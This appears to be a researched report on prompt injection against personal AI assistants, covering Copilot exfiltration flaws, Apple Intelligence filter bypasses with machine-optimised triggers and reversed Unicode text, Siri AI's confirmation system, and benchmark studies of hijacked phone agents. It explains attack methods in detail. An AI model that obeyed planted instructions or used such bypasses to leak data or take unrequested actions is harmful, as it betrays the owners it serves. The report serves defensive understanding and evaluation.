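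3. The content security policy blocked the attacker's server but permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that searches by image and fetches the picture from any address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, Bing contacted the attacker's server, and the server recorded the title.

Stealing an email's title can expose a login code, because many services put codes there. In Varonis's example, the attacker's log shows a security code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says these codes often stay valid for several minutes, which may be long enough to get into another account. Varonis says the attack could also have taken the text of emails, meeting details and company files, although the instructions it published take only a title.

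| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions were | In an email that Copilot retrieved | In the address of a search link |
| What the employee did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link |
| Why the output filter failed | It overlooked a second notation | It ran too late |
| Which permitted service passed on the data | Teams | Bing |
| What the attacker could take | Data already in the context | Data that Copilot could find by searching |

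The weakness in the list of permitted domains recurred in almost the same form. When Ravia published Copilot's list in June 2025, it included Bing, which, like Teams, could fetch outside addresses. A month later, Microsoft wrote that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and protecting against the general class. The Bing problem was a very close variant of the Teams one, so Microsoft either missed it or didn't consider it urgent.

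SearchLeak used a different way in, which was in one respect worse. Prompt partitioning depends on identifying which text came from outside, but SearchLeak placed the attacker's words where the employee's own request belonged. Even a model that followed its role tags perfectly would therefore have followed the attacker's instructions. The attacker could also choose what Copilot searched for, instead of being limited to what the employee's question had brought up.

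Varonis had used the same technique before, in an attack called Reprompt. Its researcher Dolev Taler found that it worked on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to The Next Web, he reported that flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis was surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise product, which is supposed to have stronger safeguards.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, rates SearchLeak as critical but scores its severity at only 6.5. By then, Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw on its servers and had recorded no exploitation. SearchLeak requires a click, but this explains only part of the gap between its score and EchoLeak's 9.3, since the same flaw without a click would score 7.5 under the standard formula.

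Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* presents flaws that Rehberger reported to Microsoft in 2025, including one that sent data out through a feature for previewing web pages inside Copilot rather than through images. Microsoft has patched those flaws too.

Varonis recommends that developers check model output as the browser displays it, not afterwards, and treat any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible leak. It also advises employees to inspect links before clicking, particularly Microsoft links with long, encoded queries. This second measure is much less likely to work, because ordinary Microsoft links are often long and unreadable too.

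## Apple Intelligence and the new Siri

Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws in Gemini and Copilot on their own servers. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features Apple announced in June 2024, relies where possible on a small model that runs on the owner's phone, tablet or computer, though it also uses a large one in the cloud. Running the small model on the device keeps more of the owner's data away from Apple. In 2025, researchers at RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, tested the small model's resistance to injection and found they could usually make it write what they wanted.

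### One model behind many apps

App developers can use Apple's small model for tasks such as summarising web pages or correcting spelling, instead of supplying their own. The app sends its request through an operating system interface, which passes it to the model and returns the answer. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, apps apparently can't reach the model any other way.

Every request takes the same route, so Apple can check them all. Apple has published little about how it does this, but RSAC inferred that there are two filters. The first checks for unsafe content in the request and can block the request before it reaches the model. The second checks the model's answer, and if it finds something unsafe, the app gets an error instead of the text.

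AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* calls the shared interface a central point of failure, because an attack that works on the model may work in every app that uses that model.

RSAC imagined an app that gives the model emails, web pages or PDFs, some of which an attacker has written. To make the app display forbidden text, the attacker has to get the model to drop the app's task and follow an instruction planted in one of these documents. Both the instruction and the model's answer must get past the filters.

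### A trigger that a computer wrote

For the first problem, the researchers used a *Neural Exec*, a technique that Dario Pasquini and two colleagues had published in 2024. The calendar researchers wrote their instructions by hand, but a Neural Exec comes from an optimisation program. The program searches for two strings of characters, which look like gibberish to a person, that make a model likely to carry out any instruction placed between them. The name refers to a Linux command that replaces the running program with another, much as the planted instruction replaces the app's task.

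The same two strings work with any instruction, so an attacker has to compute them only once. They also work in the middle of ordinary text that the attacker doesn't control. This could help an attacker target systems like Copilot that retrieve passages by subject, because relevant text around the instruction makes the system more likely to retrieve it.

RSAC believes outsiders can't read the internal values of Apple's model, and it doesn't explain how it found strings that worked on it. The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* (2026) adds that a small model is easier to attack this way than a large one in the cloud. That is plausible, but RSAC doesn't report a comparison test on Apple's cloud model.

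### Forbidden words written backwards

The researchers got past the filters with an invisible character from Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent the world's writing systems. The character makes software display the text after it from right to left, which is useful when a line of English contains some Arabic or Hebrew. The researchers wrote the forbidden words backwards and instructed the model to repeat them after this character. The text that reached both filters was therefore meaningless strings of letters, but the user saw the words in their normal order because software reversed the letters when displaying the answer.

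Attackers have used this trick against other security filters for years, and RSAC was surprised that it worked on Apple's. Yair's attack on Gemini's voice assistant exploited a similar gap between what the software checked and what the user perceived. In Apple's case, an app could close the gap by removing the invisible character before displaying the answer.

### What the 76 percent measured

To test the whole attack, the researchers prepared three collections:

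- **App tasks**, such as changing a text to American spelling.
- **Harmful strings**, which the researchers wrote themselves and which the model was supposed to be tricked into producing.
- **Harmless text**, taken from random Wikipedia articles.

For each trial, the researchers drew one item at random from each collection. They put the harmful string into an attack, surrounded the attack with the Wikipedia text and sent everything to the model with the app's task. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials.

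This is one of the few success rates for an attack on a major company's assistant technology, but it measures only how often the model produced the chosen words and the filters let them through. In the published example, the words were an insult to the user. The researchers sent the prompts to the model through the operating system, not through an app from the App Store, and they did not steal data or control a phone in the test. With only 100 trials, chance alone could move the result by about eight percentage points in either direction.

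RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might reach health data in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app, but the researchers didn't demonstrate either. They acknowledge that what an attacker can do depends on the data and functions the app's developer has given the model. An attacker could make an app that only summarises web pages show an insult or a link to a fake login page, but the app has no tool for sending the owner's videos anywhere.

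The filters also do little to prevent data theft. They check for unsafe content, and an instruction to copy an appointment into a message contains none. An attacker who wanted data might therefore not need the Unicode trick, and the success rate could be higher or lower than the 76 percent measured in the test.

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and somewhat more than a million people were using apps open to the attack. It based the estimate on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5 and 5 percent of customers write one. That assumption accounts for most of the tenfold range. The estimate is of people, although The Register reports the upper figure as a million apps.

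### An extra contact

Petros Efstathopoulos, RSAC's head of research, told The Register that the team had "verified" a more serious use of the technique, adding a new entry to the owner's contacts. An attacker could, for example, save their own number as "Mom" so that the owner would trust their calls and messages.

This goes beyond forced output because it changes data on the device, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Efstathopoulos didn't say which app the team used, how often they tried or how often it worked. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* refers to two RSAC papers, but the two accounts RSAC published both cover the forced-output test without describing the contact. Until RSAC publishes details, the contact shows at most that the attack can reach a tool in some app.

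### Does processing on the device help?

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025. Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which it released on 24 March 2026. Efstathopoulos said the protections stopped the attack, and RSAC had seen no sign that anyone had used it against real victims. RSAC doesn't say what Apple changed.

Processing on the device limits what the provider can see. If an email never leaves the phone, neither Apple nor someone who breaks into its servers can read it. For requests that are too difficult for the small model, Apple uses *Private Cloud Compute*, servers that are meant to keep no user data and that outside researchers can inspect. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in these servers that earned its finder $150,000. The flaw was a path traversal, in which a specially written file name leads a program to a file outside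 the folder it is supposed to use, and it did not involve injected instructions.

Prompt injection can work whether the model runs on the device or on a server, because the attacker's text reaches the model either way. NowSecure's *iOS 27 security* (2026) makes this point about models that run entirely on the device. The app around such a model may still have an internet connection, which a hijacked app could use to send data out. NowSecure has a commercial interest because it sells security tests for apps, but RSAC's results support its point.

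In some ways local processing makes defence harder. Owners had to install an update to get Apple's fix, whereas Google and Microsoft protected all their users at once. The provider is also less likely to notice an attack. Microsoft could look for signs of EchoLeak in its own Teams service, but Apple may have no comparable record of an attack that takes place entirely on someone's phone. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that nobody was attacked than it was for Copilot.

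### What the new Siri can read and do

RSAC tested a model that writes text for apps. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, also acts on the owner's behalf. Apple promised an assistant of this kind in 2024 and postponed it in March 2025, saying it needed more time. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison guessed that security was part of the reason, though Apple didn't say so, because Siri would combine private data, tools and messages from strangers.

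Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 (9to5Mac, *iOS 27*; Apple's release notes). Siri AI is still in beta. Users need an iPhone 15 Pro or newer and have to join a waiting list (Ahmed, 2026, *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*). Siri AI isn't available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, which Apple blames on the Digital Markets Act.

The new Siri can search the owner's messages, emails and photos, and take account of what is on the screen. Apple's announcement, *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*, says Siri can also find information from other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that a component called the *system orchestrator* brings this information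 together with tools that act inside apps. Gemini's orchestrator had the same central role in the calendar attacks.

At Apple's developer conference in June, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri, which had looked up the schedule online, suggested dishes from the two countries, found a friend's mention of coconut cookies in the presenter's messages, wrote an invitation with the menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. Scientific American points out that an assistant with these abilities has all three parts of Willison's trifecta. The web page and the friend's message are untrusted content, the message history is private data, and the group chat is a way to send data out.

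So far Siri AI acts mainly in Apple's own apps, including Calendar, Mail, Photos, Safari and Files. On 3 November, Apple let all developers start testing a much wider range of actions in their apps. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that developers can define their own actions and combine several into a "skill". Apple's examples include ordering goods and booking a table. Developers can submit these apps to the App Store from spring 2027.

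The owner won't always have to name the app. *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Siri AI can work out which one the owner means from the open window, a live notification or the conversation. This also gives whatever is on the screen some influence over which app acts.

### Apple's own account of the danger

Apple is unusually direct with developers about prompt injection. In *Secure your app*, a talk from the June conference, two Apple engineers say that solving indirect prompt injection is still "an active research area", so developers should assess how exposed their apps are and reduce the risk. They treat calendar entries as untrusted and broaden one element of Willison's trifecta, sending data out, to include any action with side effects.

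The engineers distinguish two things an injected instruction can do. In *data poisoning*, the assistant performs the action the owner wanted but uses the attacker's details. For example, it sends the attacker a message meant for the owner's mother. In *action poisoning*, the attacker changes the action itself. For example, the owner asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant instead opens a web address with the email's text attached.

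They illustrate the defences with Loose Leaf, an imaginary social network for tea drinkers:

| Action | What an attacker could do with it | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Order tea | Spend the owner's money | Always ask the owner first |
| Post to a public feed and fetch new posts | Publish private data | Remove personal details before the model sees them; mark fetched posts as untrusted |
| Set a brewing timer | Leave instructions in the timer's label | Ask the owner in some situations |
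| Delete a photo | Destroy data | Ask the owner; require an unlocked phone |

Even the timer is a risk, because the model chooses its label. An injected instruction could make the model write further instructions there, and they would enter a new conversation when the owner asked what timers were running. Greshake's mock assistant reinfected itself from its notes in the same way.

Marking posts as untrusted is a probabilistic defence, and the engineers, like Microsoft, recommend starting with deterministic ones. For example, the developer of an app with its own agent can add a check that runs before every tool call and blocks the call if the owner refuses.

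### When Siri has to ask

Apple says it used some of these defences in Siri AI. The most important is a system of confirmations that sits between the model and the apps:

1. The model chooses an action, such as deleting a photo.
2. The operating system looks up the action's risk. Apple has assigned risks to standard types of action, called *schemas*, and an app's action inherits the risk of the schema it uses.
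3. A separate component combines this with the current state of the system. Setting a timer may need approval in one situation and not in another.
4. If the component judges the risk to be high, Siri asks the owner. If the owner declines, the app never receives the request.

The model therefore doesn't decide whether to ask the user. But Apple doesn't say whether the model writes the question, as it did in Yair's attack on Gemini, or the operating system takes the details from the pending action.

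A confirmation prompt can mislead even when it is accurate. If an attacker has already added a contact called "Mom" with their own number, as Efstathopoulos described, the prompt "Send this to Mom?" would look right to the owner. It would help only if it also showed the number. Nobody has demonstrated using a planted contact to get past a confirmation in Siri.

Apple also doesn't publish the level of risk at which Siri asks for confirmation, and the engineers say only that confirmations are "more likely" for risky actions. The June talk explains how an action inherits its risk from a schema, but not how the system rates actions that have no schema, such as the custom actions that developers began testing in November.

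Apple also restricts what Siri can do on a locked phone, because anyone holding the phone can talk to it. Apple sets a default rule for each schema on whether the phone must be unlocked, and developers can make it stricter but not weaker. For custom actions, developers have to set the rule themselves. NowSecure's warning that Siri can trigger every sensitive action from the lock screen unless the developer forbids it applies only to these custom actions. Antipov reports Apple's warning that a bug in the test version of iOS 27.3 may sometimes let Siri AI show an app's data on a locked phone even though the developer required unlocking.

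### What owners can switch off

The simplest way to limit what Siri AI can access is not to turn it on. Once it is on, it merges with Spotlight, so the gesture people use to search for an app or a contact also opens Siri. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says Siri AI's power requires giving it deeper access, though owners can still restrict what it uses.

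Before iOS 27, EFF described a switch for each app called "Use with Siri Requests". Turning it off can help because if Siri can't read a messaging app, it can't leak private messages from the app or follow instructions that a stranger sent there. But the owner also can't ask Siri about those messages, which is much of the reason to have the assistant. 9to5Mac reported that in a July test version, Siri asked for permission before first taking data from another company's app.

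Owners can also set their Siri conversations to be deleted automatically after a time. This limits how much old material is stored but doesn't stop a new injection. In a forum thread titled *Apple Intelligence Management*, an Apple product manager wrote that organisations can turn off individual features but can't allow only those that run on the device.

KNTS reports in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly when you ask* that Siri AI can't open a web address the owner pastes into it, and that Apple told the model in a test version to say so plainly. Apple gave no reason. The limit closes one route for prompt injection by keeping a page an attacker chose out of the context, although Siri still uses information from the web to answer questions.

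### No published attack so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published prompt injection attack on Siri AI. This is only weak evidence that Siri AI would resist one, because it has been out for less than three months, many owners have had to wait for access, and most actions in other companies' apps aren't publicly available yet. Rehberger and the calendar researchers had far longer to study Gemini.

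The risk could also grow if Apple lets Siri do more without being asked. Nassi and colleagues warned that assistants that automatically process incoming messages could permit zero-click attacks. Their attack worked only if the victim asked about the calendar, and the party example in Apple's demonstration also began with a request. Apple Intelligence can already summarise notifications, which often contain strangers' words. If the model that writes a summary has no tools, an injected instruction can only make the summary false. If a later version could also reply to the message or add an event, a stranger might be able to trigger an action just by sending a text.

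## Controlled tests of phone agents and email assistants

The researchers who hijacked Gemini and Copilot showed that their attacks could work but rarely reported how often. RSAC was an exception, reporting a 76 percent success rate against Apple's small model. Controlled tests are meant to measure how often attacks succeed. Researchers give an agent a series of ordinary tasks, plant an instruction in each one and measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Most of these tests use research agents on simulated phones, not finished products. Their results range from zero to 100 percent, and much of that variation comes from how the tests were designed.

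### How a screen becomes input

Some agents operate a phone the way a person does, by looking at the screen and tapping. Android's Computer Control is one example. Such an agent repeats a short loop:

1. Software takes a screenshot. Often it also copies the *accessibility tree*, a structured list of the elements in the interface that Android provides for accessibility services.
2. The model receives this material together with the owner's task and chooses one action, such as a tap, a swipe or some text to type.
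3. The software carries out the action on the phone, and the loop starts again.

The model receives the screen as a single image, so everything on it enters the model's context. If the owner has asked the agent to buy batteries, the screen may show the shop's buttons, a seller's product description, a customer's review and a text message that has just arrived. A person knows that the shop made the "Buy" button and that a stranger wrote the review. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes an attack that works because agents cannot reliably tell user content from an app's own controls. The attacker needs to control only ordinary user content, such as comments or profile text.

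The accessibility tree can also contain text that the owner cannot see. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) built an app that displayed harmless text but carried an instruction in a hidden element, which agents found in the tree. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) points out that a person using a conventional app interprets the screen before giving any input, so text that nobody notices has no effect. An agent can act on such text without a person interpreting the screen first.

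A manipulated agent's mistakes can look like ordinary troubleshooting. *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an owner who asks an agent to delete some recipes. An attacker has worded one item's title like an error message. The agent interprets this as a fault in the app and opens the phone's settings to clear the app's data.

### What a few words from a stranger can do

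Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write a post, a message or a product description but could not alter an app or Android. They prepared 122 tasks in 12 apps. When the agent reached a chosen screen, their software replaced some of the text with misleading text, which averaged ten tokens. They tested 13 combinations of six agents and various models. The text misled the agents in 42 percent of runs on average, with rates ranging from 8.8 to 59 percent.

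"Misled" means that the agent tapped where the attacker wanted or abandoned the task early. An agent that made the wrong tap could still recover and finish its task. The test therefore shows how easily a stranger can divert an agent, but it doesn't measure theft or damage. The agents completed 17 percent of their tasks under attack, compared with 31 percent without it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, checked whether injected instructions caused actual damage. They planted the instructions in emails, text messages, web pages, social posts, stored files, calendar entries and tool output. After each of 142 tasks in 13 apps, a program inspected the phone to see, for example, whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. A language model judged the unclear cases. The attacks succeeded fully or partly between 40.4 and 66.9 percent of the time, depending on the agent.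 The rate was highest for Gemini 3 Pro and 47.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

Instructions in emails and text messages worked well against all four general-purpose models tested. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that agents treat such messages as having some authority. Instructions in tool output succeeded least often against every agent. This somewhat supports having assistants call published functions instead of reading screens, although the calendar attacks on Gemini also arrived through a tool's output.

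MAI-UI-8B, a small model, followed the attacker at the lowest rate, but it was also the least competent agent. In 53 of the 142 tasks it never reached the planted text, and the researchers excluded those tasks from the calculation. In the other 89, it followed the attacker 40.4 percent of the time. Counting all 142 tasks would have lowered its rate to 25 percent, making the agent look safer because it often failed to reach the planted text.

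### Why the percentages differ so much

*GhostEI-Bench* tested agents on an *emulator*, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, and interrupted them with pop-up windows and fake text messages. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) report that attackers compromised GPT-5 in 16.4 percent of cases and the worst model in 56.3 percent. These rates depend on which tasks are counted. GPT-5's rate excludes the 37 of 110 tasks that it failed on its own, and attacks succeeded in 12 of the remaining 73. Counting all 110 tasks would lower the rate to 10.9 percent. The higher figure is a better guide to a future agent that makes fewer such mistakes.

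The 110 cases also include 35 that are not injections. In 24 of these, the user asks for something harmful, and the other 11 test whether the agent mishandles sensitive information already on the phone. The remaining 75 cases use pop-ups and messages. A pop-up over another app requires a permission that Android does not grant by default, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MobileProbe*, so a stranger who has only the user's phone number could not carry out some of these attacks.

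Similar models can score very differently in two tests. The commercial agent UI-TARS-1.5 was the most resistant agent Liu and colleagues tested, at 8.8 percent. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 47 percent in *GhostEI-Bench*. The difference in version may explain part of the gap, but the attacks and scoring also differ.

| Test | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
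| Liu and colleagues | Text that strangers can normally write | A wrong tap or an early stop | 8.8–59.0% |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | Messages, web pages, posts, stored records and tool output | Full or partial harm, once the agent has reached the text | 40.4–66.9% |
| Chen, Song and colleagues | Mostly pop-ups and fake text messages | Full or partial compliance, leaving out the agent's own failures | 16.4–56.3% |

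### Notifications and calendars on real phones

Deivasigamani and colleagues ran tests that were more like the attacks on Gemini. They used physical Android phones and planted instructions in places such as notifications, calendar descriptions, notes and contacts. In most of their tests, the instruction told the agent to leave its task, open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in its answer. A build number is harmless, but fetching it shows that the agent followed the planted instruction instead of its owner's.

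They tested two agent programs, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two models that anyone can download, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B. The last row below is the average for the eight kinds of injection that both programs faced:

| Where the instruction was | MobileRun with Gemma | MobileRun with Qwen | Mobile-Use with Gemma | Mobile-Use with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
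| Calendar description | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Average of eight | 80% | 49% | 75% | 15% |

The Qwen model completed the attacker's task 49 percent of the time in one program and 15 percent in the other. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect how often attacks succeed, and a rate measured for a model may not apply to a product built on it.

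The zeros are limited evidence because each comes from only five trials. An attack that works 45 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all five. In two of the five calendar trials, Qwen in Mobile-Use also took at least one step towards the attacker's goal before it stopped.

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a screenshot to the text makes an agent safer by helping it notice hidden instructions. Deivasigamani and colleagues found that screenshots reduced the success rate of attacks against Gemma from 89 to 62 percent when MobileRun planned its steps in advance. When it acted directly, screenshots raised the rate slightly, from 85 to 90 percent. In a separate test on single screens, Liu and colleagues misled GPT-5 in 11.5 percent of cases when it had only text and in 24.5 percent when it also had a picture. Their attacks were visible in both the text and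 the picture, so the picture could not expose them.

### When the attacker can revise the attack

The tests so far used attacks that somebody had prepared in advance. A real attacker who fails can reword the message, and Jin and colleagues built a system that does this automatically:

1. The system runs the agent on an ordinary task and records the screens it passes through.
2. It looks for a screen that an attacker could write on and where the agent is about to do something consequential.
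3. A language model writes several messages that suit the app and the moment.
4. The agent does the task again with a message in place, and another model judges whether it ignored, refused, partly followed or fully followed the instruction.
5. The system rewrites the most promising messages and tries again, until one works or it has used up a budget of 15 evaluations for that task.

They tried this on 83 attack scenarios in 12 apps. One of the targets was Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in a simulated phone without the protections of Google's assistant. Attack texts adapted from the benchmarks of Liu and colleagues and of Chen, Song and colleagues succeeded against it 6.8 percent of the time, which alone would have made the model seem fairly safe. The revised attacks succeeded 85.1 percent of the time.

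Nearly half the scenarios use a fake dialog box, and the attack counts as successful if the agent presses "Accept". These scenarios require the owner to have installed a tampered app. The others use only text in emails, messages, posts and similar places. Revision raised the success rate in these text-only scenarios from 10.6 to 81.8 percent, so the result doesn't depend on tampered apps.

Another possible weakness is that in a third of the scenarios the attacker only tries to make the agent fail its task, and the agent may fail without an attack. But those attacks had the lowest success rate against Gemini, 75 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for attacks meant to expose private information.

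The more serious limit is that the system monitored the agent performing the same task it later attacked. A stranger who sends an email does not know what the recipient will ask for, but could still practise on their own phone, as Yair did, and prepare for common requests.

Agents take different routes through the same task, and an agent that never opens the page containing the attack is counted as safe. The system also reduced this problem by choosing a location for each agent instead of planting the attack at a fixed point. The three agents never encountered the planted text in 4 to 6 percent of tasks, compared with 12 to 23 percent when a human expert chose the location.

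Defences have a similar weakness, because a developer has to release a defence before the attacker decides how to get round it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that beat most of 12 published defences.

Some simple defences do little even against attacks that do not adapt. Chen, Li and colleagues added a standing instruction telling the model not to trust what it read on the phone. The attacks' success rate fell from 51.6 to 37 percent for one model and from 57.9 to 41.5 percent for another. Much of that drop came from agents that gave up. The number of tasks in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to do its job rose from 2 to 20 for the first model and from 5 to 19 for the second. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of attacks, which helped only a little.

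*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which participants could adapt their attacks on an email assistant. Microsoft has released the attacks, and developers can replay them on a new assistant. They are probably harder to resist than attacks that nobody has tried against a working defence. But the published set is fixed, so a developer can tune an assistant to resist those particular attacks.

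It is hard to compare the email challenge against Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 6,000 attempts failed, with the much less reassuring 85 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the models and the attackers' goals were different. Jin and colleagues' system could also see every step the agent took, whereas the sender of an email normally sees only the reply, if there is one.

### The newest figures from the developers

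OpenAI and Anthropic report much lower rates in their own tests of more recent models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results that OpenAI published in August 2026 for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Instructions placed in material that the model received through a tool, such as an email or a web page, succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. These are single-attempt rates averaged over OpenAI's test environments.

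Sol did far better against direct injection, failing on about 0.05 percent of the direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. This is the less relevant result for an assistant that reads other people's messages.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 0.41 percent against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts at each scenario. The improvement may not extend to computer use. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, resists attacks on agents about as well as its predecessors, and that its computer-use score falls between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

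None of these percentages applies to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models in December 2026. The detailed results for a graphical interface are the February figures for Opus 4.6, which are even older.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A low rate for single attempts can still give an attacker good odds. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

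1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At the 3.77 percent success rate OpenAI measured for Sol, the attacker would have about a 50 percent chance after 18 attempts and a 98 percent chance after 100.

For the test by Jin and colleagues, the formula gives about a 65 percent chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed, if each has a 6.8 percent chance. Some of the rise to 85 percent could therefore come from trying more often, although resending the same failed message would probably help much less than the formula implies.

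Real attempts often aren't independent. If they had been for Opus 4.6, an attack that worked 17.8 percent of the time would have reached a 78.6 percent success rate after about eight attempts, but it took 200. A likely reason is that the attack succeeded quickly in some scenarios but failed almost every time in others, where repeating it achieved little.

In an extreme case, one assistant in 100 might always obey a certain message, because of its settings or its owner's apps, while the other 99 never do. The average success rate would be 1 percent. An attacker who sent the message 100 times to one randomly chosen person would still have a 1 percent chance of success. If the attacker instead sent it once each to 100 randomly chosen people, the chance that at least one assistant obeyed would be about 63 percent. The simple calculation can therefore be more accurate for a mass mailing than for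 a campaign against one person.

Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker who learns from each failure improves the odds of the next attempt, as the system built by Jin and colleagues did. But failed attempts can warn the defender. Google can change the rules for Gemini as soon as it learns of a new attack, and an owner who sees several strange messages may stop asking the assistant to read them.

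By the same arithmetic, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95 percent standard. That upper limit is 0.05 percent for the 6,000 emails to Opus 4.6 and about 0.4 percent for the 720 attempts on Anthropic's coding tool. At a rate of 0.05 percent, a message that reached a million assistants would hijack about 500 of them. The real uncertainty is larger, because participants in a challenge tend to try similar ideas and somebody may later find a better one. OpenAI similarly warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

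### What simulated phones leave out

Attack success rates on simulated phones poorly predict success rates on real products. The research agents mostly lack the classifiers and confirmations that protect Gemini's users, and Chen, Li and colleagues deliberately left safety instructions out of their main test. The same messages could therefore work far less often on an ordinary owner's phone than the 85 percent rate measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues could find only one commercially available phone agent to test, because the others ran only on desktop computers or had not been fully released.

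The tests can also miss dangers in real products because they do not include an owner who asks follow-up questions, misunderstands the assistant or says "yes" while driving. Delayed tool invocation and Yair's disguised questions both depended on such replies, so a test in which the agent works alone would not find them.

Researchers also leave out some ways that text can reach an agent. Chen, Li and colleagues did not test notifications or pop-ups. Jin and colleagues excluded notifications because banners disappear quickly and hold little text. Excluding them is reasonable for an agent that looks at the screen, but Gemini fetched the text of waiting notifications through a tool, which is how Yair's attacks reached it.

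Most content in real apps is harmless, so researchers have to plant an attack in each task to learn how an agent responds. A 42 percent success rate in such a test, for example, applies only when the agent encounters an attack. How often an ordinary owner's agent encounters one depends on what attackers are sending.

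## What real attackers have done

The people who hijacked Gemini, Copilot and Apple's small model were all researchers, and they reported their findings to the companies. It is harder to establish whether criminals also hijack assistants, partly because security companies use "in the wild" for very different things. It can mean *planted text*, an instruction left where an AI system might read it. It can also mean an *attempted attack*, in which someone aims such an instruction at real people or systems to gain something at their expense. *Completed harm* means that an assistant obeyed such an instruction and someone lost data, money or control of a device.

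By early December 2026 there was plenty of evidence of planted text and some evidence of attempted attacks, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an outside attacker had stolen anything or controlled a device through a personal assistant. Attackers have done damage through other AI products. Jungco mentions that they hijacked the Obama White House's Instagram account by exploiting Meta's AI support, but that service works for Meta rather than for the account's owner.

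### What the companies and researchers have said

The statements about EchoLeak are the best supported. On 11 June 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with it "before our customers were impacted". Windows Central reported that Gruss, whose company found the flaw, also said the evidence suggested no customers were affected. On 14 June CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded "Exploitation: none" for EchoLeak. This probably adds little evidence, since CISA would have had to rely on Microsoft to know what happened on Microsoft's servers.

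Google's Wen told Wired in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws behind the calendar attacks and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google is better placed than anyone to know, but Wen didn't explain how it had checked. A hijacked Gemini would leave a record of a calendar question followed by a command to open a window. Owners ask for both, so an attack could look like normal use.

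The evidence is weakest for the notification attack. In early June 2026, The Hacker News wrote that there was no evidence attackers had used it, but named no source. On 4 June, Jungco attributed the same statement to SafeBreach, but Yair's post for SafeBreach doesn't address the question. As Yair reports it, Google's confirmation of 14 November 2025 concerned only the fix. The statement may therefore mean only that nobody had reported an attack.

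Incident databases can lead readers to overcount real attacks. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entries include *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). Both concern researchers' demonstrations and neither describes a victim, but anyone counting by title would record two attacks on Gemini's users.

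### Instructions planted on web pages

Several groups looked for injected instructions in 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) also searched it for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's own monitoring data for *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email that try to write to an assistant's memory.

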